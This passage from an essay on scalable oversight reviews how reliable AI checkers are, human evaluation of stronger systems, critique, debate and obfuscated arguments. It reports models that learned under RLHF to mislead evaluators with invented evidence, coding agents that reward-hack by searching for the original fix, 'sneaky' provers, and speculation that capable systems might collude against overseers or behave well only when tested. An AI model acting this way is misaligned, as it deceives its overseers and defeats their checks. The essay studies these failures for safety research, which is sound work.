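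Label errors also matter more as generators improve. If 2% of correct solutions are labelled wrong, they make up under 1% of all solutions labelled wrong when the generator is right 30% of the time, but 28% when it is right 95% of the time. Zhou and colleagues used an answer-matching program and a language model to decide which solutions were wrong, so label errors could account for part of the fall from 68% to 17%. Their examples of consistent but mistaken reasoning suggest that much of the fall is real.

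### Bootstrapping

A checker's own verdicts can't serve as the labels for testing its reliability, although using them would avoid the need for another checker. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel gave the standard example in *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000). A driver named Roxanne trusts her petrol gauge without having tested it. When she sees that it reads "full", she believes that the tank is full, and so concludes that the gauge is right. After many such readings, she infers that the gauge is reliable.

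Vogel meant the example as an objection to theories on which a reliable process is enough for knowledge, even if the person has no evidence of its reliability. If the gauge is accurate, such theories seem to imply that Roxanne knows each step of her argument, and so can learn that the gauge is accurate just by reading it. Stewart Cohen, in *Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (2002), argued that the same problem affects any theory on which a source can give us knowledge before we know it is reliable.

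Philosophers disagree about which step to reject, but the odds rule shows why the procedure doesn't test the gauge. The gauge's readings match Roxanne's beliefs about the tank with probability 1 whether the gauge is accurate or stuck. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and even a thousand matches don't change the odds that the gauge is accurate. Filling the tank from a measured can would test the gauge, because a stuck gauge could fail.

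Training a model on its own majority answer resembles Roxanne's procedure. The model answers a question several times and earns a reward for each answer that matches the most common one. This can help for a while. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's review, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct, because wrong answers rarely matched the wrong majority answer and so correctly earned no reward. In a longer run from another study, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps, while the reward kept rising because the model agreed with itself more often.

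### When agreement is evidence of reliability

Agreement between separate instruments can be evidence that they are reliable in a way that an instrument's agreement with itself can't. In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann model an instrument as either reliable, so that its report is always true, or unreliable, so that it reports at random. Let h be the prior probability of the claim, r the prior probability that an instrument is reliable, and a the probability that an unreliable one gives a positive report. A single positive report has probability h if the instrument is reliable and a if it isn't, so it raises confidence in the instrument only if h is greater than a.

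Suppose the claim is "this output is correct", with h = 0.3, r = 0.5 and a = 0.5. The table compares separate checkers, whose faults are independent, with one checker that always gives the same verdict on the same output.

| Positive reports | Separate checkers: output correct | Separate checkers: each one reliable | One checker repeated: output correct | One checker repeated: reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
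| 0 | 30% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| 1 | 56% | 38% | 56% | 38% |
| 2 | 79% | 53% | 56% | 38% |
| 3 | 92% | 61% | 56% | 38% |

The first report raises confidence in the output but lowers confidence in the checker, because the output was probably wrong to begin with and a random checker returns "correct" half the time. If a second and third checker agree, the best explanation is that the output is correct and most of the checkers are reliable. Confidence in each checker can approach r/(r + (1 − r)a), or 67% here. The repeated checker gives no further evidence after its first report.

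This depends on two assumptions that language-model judges often violate. The first is that the checkers' faults are independent. If all the unreliable checkers accept the same wrong outputs, three reports may provide little more evidence than one. The second is that unreliable checkers sometimes reject outputs. If they accept everything, so that a is 1, agreement still makes the output more credible, but confidence in each checker never rises above the initial 50%.

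Bovens and Hartmann also found that repeated reports from one instrument can be stronger evidence than reports from separate instruments. Suppose that r and a are both 0.2, and that an unreliable instrument's reports are random and independent of each other. Two positive reports then multiply the odds of the claim by 7.25 if they come from one instrument, compared with 5.1 if they come from separate instruments. An unreliable instrument that rarely gives positive reports is unlikely to give two, so the second is strong evidence that the instrument works. Reports from a checker with a systematic fault aren't independent in this way, so developers shouldn't count on this advantage.

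### Methods in practice

Planting errors in a checker's workload solves the labelling problem, because whoever inserts an error knows it is there, but the result applies only to the kind of error planted. Gupta and Joshi report that one reward model accepted just 2.0% of deliberately corrupted answers. The rate may be higher for answers a model got wrong by itself, given Han's point about a generator's own errors. Planted errors are therefore more useful for showing that a checker is bad, or has got worse, than for showing that it is good.

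Auditing a random sample of accepted outputs estimates precision directly and needs far fewer labels than estimating α. If an auditor finds no wrong outputs among 300 accepted ones, the rule of three gives a precision of at least 99%. At a base rate of 1%, showing the same precision by estimating α would require labeling about 33,000 wrong outputs. The generator still has to produce around 33,000 outputs to yield 300 acceptances, but only those 300 need labels. The audit's estimate applies only at the base rate where the sample was taken, and it depends on the auditor's accuracy. If the auditor catches only 70% of wrong acceptances, finding none in 300 limits them to 1.4% of accepted outputs instead of 1%. If the auditor shares a blind spot with the checker, the audit gives no limit on the errors that both miss.

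Neither method is likely to find a rare input that an opponent could submit every time. Adversarial probing looks for such inputs. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's review, researchers searched the words that judges were likely to produce and found ones that pushed α above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. More realistic additions to an answer raised α only to between 27.5% and 58% for judges based on Llama. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but an attack may fail only because the attacker didn't look hard enough. For example, one reward model resisted attacks based on its internal gradients, but a generator trained against it still exploited it.

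For training, Gupta and Joshi propose that researchers report both error rates on the generator's own outputs at the start and end of each run, along with adversarial probes and the score from a trusted checker. The two measurements would show whether α had changed if the samples were large enough. With 300 wrong outputs at each point, a rise in α from 1% to 2% would produce, on average, three false acceptances at the start and six at the end, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The proposal also requires trustworthy labels at the end of training, when the outputs are probably hardest to judge.

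A newer approach certifies how often a checker's choices are correct without estimating α. In best-of-N sampling, developers often plot accuracy against the number of answers sampled and pick the number that looks best. The optimiser's curse applies to that choice too. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) constructs a band that covers the whole curve at once with 95% confidence, so it remains valid whichever number the developer picks after seeing the results.

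For 100 questions, up to 64 answers per question and a margin of about 3 percentage points, a simple design needed 192,000 generated answers, while Sarkar and Baichoo's method needed 79,133. Their method returns to every question in each round, so it doesn't need extra answers to allow for drawing an unusually easy or hard set. Some of the 79,133 are needed because a rare wrong answer might outscore all the others. Such an answer may not appear in a short test but can still decide the result when the checker chooses among 64.

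The certificate covers that generator, checker and list of questions, although Sarkar and Baichoo extend the method to questions drawn from a wider population. It also relies on labels marking which answers are correct. A margin of 3 points is precise enough for choosing how many answers to sample, but too wide to show that only 1 in 10,000 chosen answers is wrong.

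## Whether checking stays easier than producing

Measuring a checker's reliability always depends at some point on a person who can tell correct outputs from wrong ones. If AI systems come to outperform all their overseers at a task, that person will be less capable at it than the system. Many researchers think such a person could still judge the system's outputs, because judging work usually takes less skill than doing it.

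### The argument for weaker overseers

Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, gave a clear statement of this view when he worked at OpenAI. The argument has three steps:

1. Evaluating work is easier than producing it.
2. An overseer can therefore recognise and reject bad work, even from a more capable system.
3. Training or selecting on the overseer's verdicts therefore yields good work.

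For the first step, Leike notes that spectators can follow a chess game they could never have played and buyers can compare phones they couldn't build. His most relevant example is academic review. A paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, and committees can agree by making the same mistakes.

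Leike's goal is limited to having AI systems do alignment research that people can evaluate, and doesn't extend to overseeing every future system. He also gives exceptions to the principle that checking is easier than producing, such as signatures, which are easier to write than to authenticate. He warns that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than honest work.

Even if an expert finds checking work easier than producing it, checking may still be too hard for a novice. Marking a physics exam without an answer key takes less time than sitting it, but the marker still has to know physics.

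The third step fails if the overseer makes exploitable errors. A commenter on Leike's plan in *A minimal viable product for alignment* objects that rewarding research that looks promising to a reviewer also rewards research that fools the reviewer. Leike accepts that any measure of research quality can be over-optimised, but thinks some measures will be useful for a while.

### What short certificates show

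In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei uses sudoku as an example of a task that is easier to check than to do. Solving a puzzle can take many attempts, but checking a completed grid only requires looking for repeated numbers in nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes.

A yes-or-no problem is in the class *NP* if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. For example, if the question is whether a grid puzzle has a solution, the completed grid is the certificate. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP have no method that always finds the answer quickly, which would make checking a certificate easier than finding the answer.

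This doesn't show that checking is easier in general, because a problem belongs to NP only if its "yes" answers are easy to check. Many properties people care about have no known short certificate. Wei's other example is a website like Instagram, which takes years to build, but anyone can quickly see whether it works. A visitor can see that the pages load but can't see whether the site keeps private messages private.

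Suppose a program takes one 64-bit number as input and leaks a password on exactly one of the roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years, but if someone names the bad input, a single run confirms the leak. In this case, a claim that the program has a flaw is much easier to check than a claim that it has none.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that verification is not easier than generation in general. One of his examples is writing a program that eventually stops. Such a program is easy to write, but no method can decide for every possible program whether it stops.

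The usual reply is that an overseer doesn't have to decide whether every program stops. They can accept only programs that obviously stop or that come with a proof they can follow, and send back the rest. This policy keeps α low by tolerating a low β. It works against confusing programs, but Wentworth is concerned about an adversary who looks for programs that seem obviously fine and aren't. He argues that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error.

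Defenders answer that another AI system could look for the hidden flaw, since an overseer can usually confirm it once it is pointed out. Entries in a contest for programs with hidden malicious behaviour are apparently fairly easy to understand once explained. Wentworth replies that people would rarely notice hard-to-confirm flaws, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that such flaws are rare. Researchers can still look for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm, which would show how quickly the difficulty grows.

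### Plans with consequences nobody can foresee

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) argues that people cannot judge a dangerous system's plans by inspection. A plan's effects depend on the world as well as the plan's text, and a system that is better than people in some domain will consider options they haven't thought of. If people could foresee all the effects of its plan, he argues, the system would be much weaker than they are in that domain. He compares an overseer to someone in the thirteenth century who sees the design of an air conditioner. They could inspect every part and still not understand why cold air comes out, because they don't know the relevant physics.

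People can test many results without understanding how they came about, which partly answers Yudkowsky's argument. Someone who didn't understand the air conditioner could still switch it on and feel the air, and drug trials work in the same way. But a trial is only suitable when people can survive a bad result. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for plans that people can carry out only once, and for systems that behave well in tests because they recognise that they are being tested.

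### When errors can be tolerated

In *Low-stakes alignment*, Christiano describes conditions under which an overseer doesn't have to catch every bad decision. A situation is *low-stakes* if any small group of decisions matters little, so that people care only about average behaviour over a long period. If the system starts to behave badly, its developers can collect new data and retrain it before it does anything irreversible.

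Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, k the number of decisions the system makes before retraining can take account of a mistake, and T the total number of decisions. Christiano's target is a total loss, compared with a system that does what people want, of no more than about

ρ × k × √T,

ignoring a constant factor. If ρ is $100 and k is 10, this comes to $100,000 over 10,000 decisions, or $10 each. Over a million decisions it comes to $1 million, or $1 each. The average loss falls because the system keeps learning. But if a single decision could cost $1 billion, the limit over a million decisions would be $10 trillion, which is no protection.

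Christiano gives reasons to expect that training could meet the target, but no proof for neural networks. The argument also assumes that developers have a good objective to train on. Low stakes make it safe to discover mistakes late, but don't help with mistakes that the overseer never discovers. If an overseer approves the same kind of bad decision every time, retraining reinforces it. Christiano acknowledges that even if every decision is low-stakes, the world could still deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people don't understand.

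### How human checkers do under pressure

An early experiment, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), tested whether training a model can make people worse at checking its work. People judged the work of language models before and after RLHF. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and people had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and people had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests.

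| Task and reward | Change in approval | α before training | α after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed, so nearly all the extra approval was unearned. Wen and colleagues measured α on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder problems can't explain its rise. A person's approval of a program could multiply the odds that it was correct by at most 3.4 before training and at most 2.1 afterwards.

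After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few simple tests that people tended to write. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become careless.

When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often, so the imperfect reward seems to have caused most of the problem. One detection method was nearly perfect at recognising a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than chance on the models trained with the imperfect reward. This is another reason to be wary of tests based on planted errors. The models were small and are now old, and people with more time might have done better, but developers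 had not set out to make the models misleading.

Newer models can also persuade people better than human experts can. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, in written conversations about British policy. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, people who talked to an AI system gave a charity about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who had a neutral conversation. Those who talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more than the neutral group.

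The study doesn't measure α because its participants were forming opinions, not marking answers right or wrong. Its most relevant finding for oversight is that people could barely tell when the persuader was wrong. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also about as persuasive as accurate ones.

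The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much they wrote. They averaged 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted an AI system to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters given extra coaching. Limiting how much a system can say may therefore protect an overseer more than asking the overseer to concentrate harder.

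### Rewards for coding agents

Some developers think checking software has already become harder than producing it. The Qwen team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that coding agents now produce complex solutions easily, but that those solutions are hard to check reliably. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) likewise finds that verifying an agent's behaviour is often a greater obstacle than limits on its ability.

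According to the Qwen team, a good checker has to be practical to run throughout training, faithful to what the user wants, and robust against a model trained to score well. Tests are practical to run and fairly robust but cover little of what users want. Language-model judges are also practical to run and cover more, but models learn to exploit them. Experts are faithful and robust but too slow to use throughout training.

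In one experiment, the team trained a model to fix software bugs and added a monitor that reviewed the model's actions, such as online searches for the original fix. The team penalised attempts that the monitor flagged, and regularly updated the monitor after an AI reviewer looked for new shortcuts. The table gives averages over three sets of tasks.

| Result | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
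| Passed the tests, not flagged | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests, flagged | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who looked only at the tests would have chosen the model trained without the monitor. However, the same monitor both penalized shortcuts and counted them, so any shortcut it missed appears in the table as honest work.

The paper concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve, and calls reward hacking inevitable under sustained optimisation of an imperfect objective. Its experiments support only the weaker conclusion that developers had to keep repairing the checkers they tried. It cites Skalse and colleagues for inevitability, but they make a more limited claim. The experiments also do not compare the difficulty of checking a program with that of writing it, though they do show that running tests, the easy form of checking,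 is no longer enough on its own.

### Critique and debate

*Critique* relies on flaws being easier to confirm than to find. One model produces an answer, another looks for flaws in it, and a weaker judge decides whether those flaws are real. Leike describes early work at OpenAI in which a model's critiques helped people find 50% more flaws than they did unaided.

Suppose a judge working alone accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones. A critic finds the flaw in 80% of the wrong solutions that would have passed, and convinces the judge of 90% of those flaws. This cuts α, the share of wrong solutions accepted, from 0.4 to about 0.11. If the critic's mistaken objections also make the judge reject 10% of the correct solutions it would have accepted, β, the share of correct solutions accepted, falls from 0.9 to 0.81, and the likelihood ratio rises from 2.25 to 7.2. But if the critic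 learns to persuade the judge to reject 60% of those correct solutions, β falls to 0.36. J, or β − α, then falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so the critic makes the judge less useful for training.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found similar conditions in experiments on code and logic. Critics helped when they were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked their claims instead of just summarising them. Three of five combinations of models met both conditions, and judges in all three improved significantly over a baseline in which a single model argued for an answer. In the other two, debate had no effect, and the judge checked much less of the work after a critique. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable improvement.

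In *debate*, two models criticize each other's arguments before a judge. Each gains what the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The method assumes that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie, that a debater can't win more easily by exploiting the judge's weaknesses than by telling the truth, and that the debaters don't cooperate. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently capable systems to cooperate with each other against their overseers.

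Early results on debate were mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recounts that short debates did not make judges more accurate on a reading test, but that debate beat a single adviser when only the debaters could see the source text. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that such studies told the adviser to defend the wrong answer half the time. An adviser that usually tells the truth would be harder for debate to beat.

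The strongest recent evidence comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge could solve only about two thirds of the problems itself, and neither model saw the correct answers. In the debate version, the model learned both to solve problems and to criticise solutions. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver and critic were each rewarded with their share of the votes. If six votes went to the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

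| Training signal | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with correct answers. Accuracy then fell without a critic, as the model learned to fool the judge, but held up much longer with one. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important than the higher peak, because a developer without correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training. Slower training may explain part of the difference in timing, since the debate version used a quarter of the learning rate and devoted only half of each batch to solving problems.

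The result also depended on a word limit. Without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every debate, even when the solution was correct. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also stopped the critic from explaining subtle errors. In concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, solvers became more accurate, but critics learned to win with spurious objections. Debate can therefore lead the critic, rather than the solver, to game the judge.

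A less adversarial format may suit some judges better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), models worked through their disagreements step by step instead of trying to win. The weakest judge's results were 6.3% better on average than with debate, but those of two stronger judges were 3.7% and 2.8% worse.

*Prover–verifier training* is meant to make solutions easier to check. Developers train a small verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. They reward a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. They then train the verifier on the sneaky prover's solutions and repeat the cycle. When OpenAI researchers tried this on school mathematics in 2024, people became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions but worse at checking the sneaky prover's. The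 method needs problems with known answers, so it can help on other problems only if the prover still writes checkable solutions for them.

### Obfuscated arguments

Critique and debate work only if someone can find the flaw. The *obfuscated-arguments* objection is that a dishonest debater can build a long argument with a flaw that neither side can locate.

Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, and supports this by dividing the possible factors into a million ranges and claiming that none of them contains a factor. Fast tests can show that a number is not prime without revealing its factors, so the opponent may know that the debater is wrong. But to identify which of the million claims is false, the opponent would have to find a factor, which may be infeasible for any computer. In this case the judge could run the fast test too. Most questions have no such test, so the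 judge hears only the opponent's claim that there must be a mistake somewhere.

The opponent could point out that long arguments are fragile. If each of 100 steps has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only about 37%. But the same objection applies to an honest argument of 100 steps, so a judge can't use it to reject obfuscated arguments without also rejecting many true conclusions.

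In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a reply called *prover–estimator debate*. One debater breaks the question into smaller claims, and the other gives the probability that each claim is true instead of having to find a flaw. The first debater can challenge a probability as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent uses. The proof requires the answer to be stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't change it. An argument that fails if any one of a million steps is wrong does not meet this condition. An honest debater would need to find another argument for the same conclusion that does, and there may not be one.

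Current experiments provide little evidence about how often this problem would arise. In Kenton's study, a critic could read an entire solution and often needed only to point to one bad step. A dishonest debater has many more places to hide a flaw in a plan for a large software system or a research programme.
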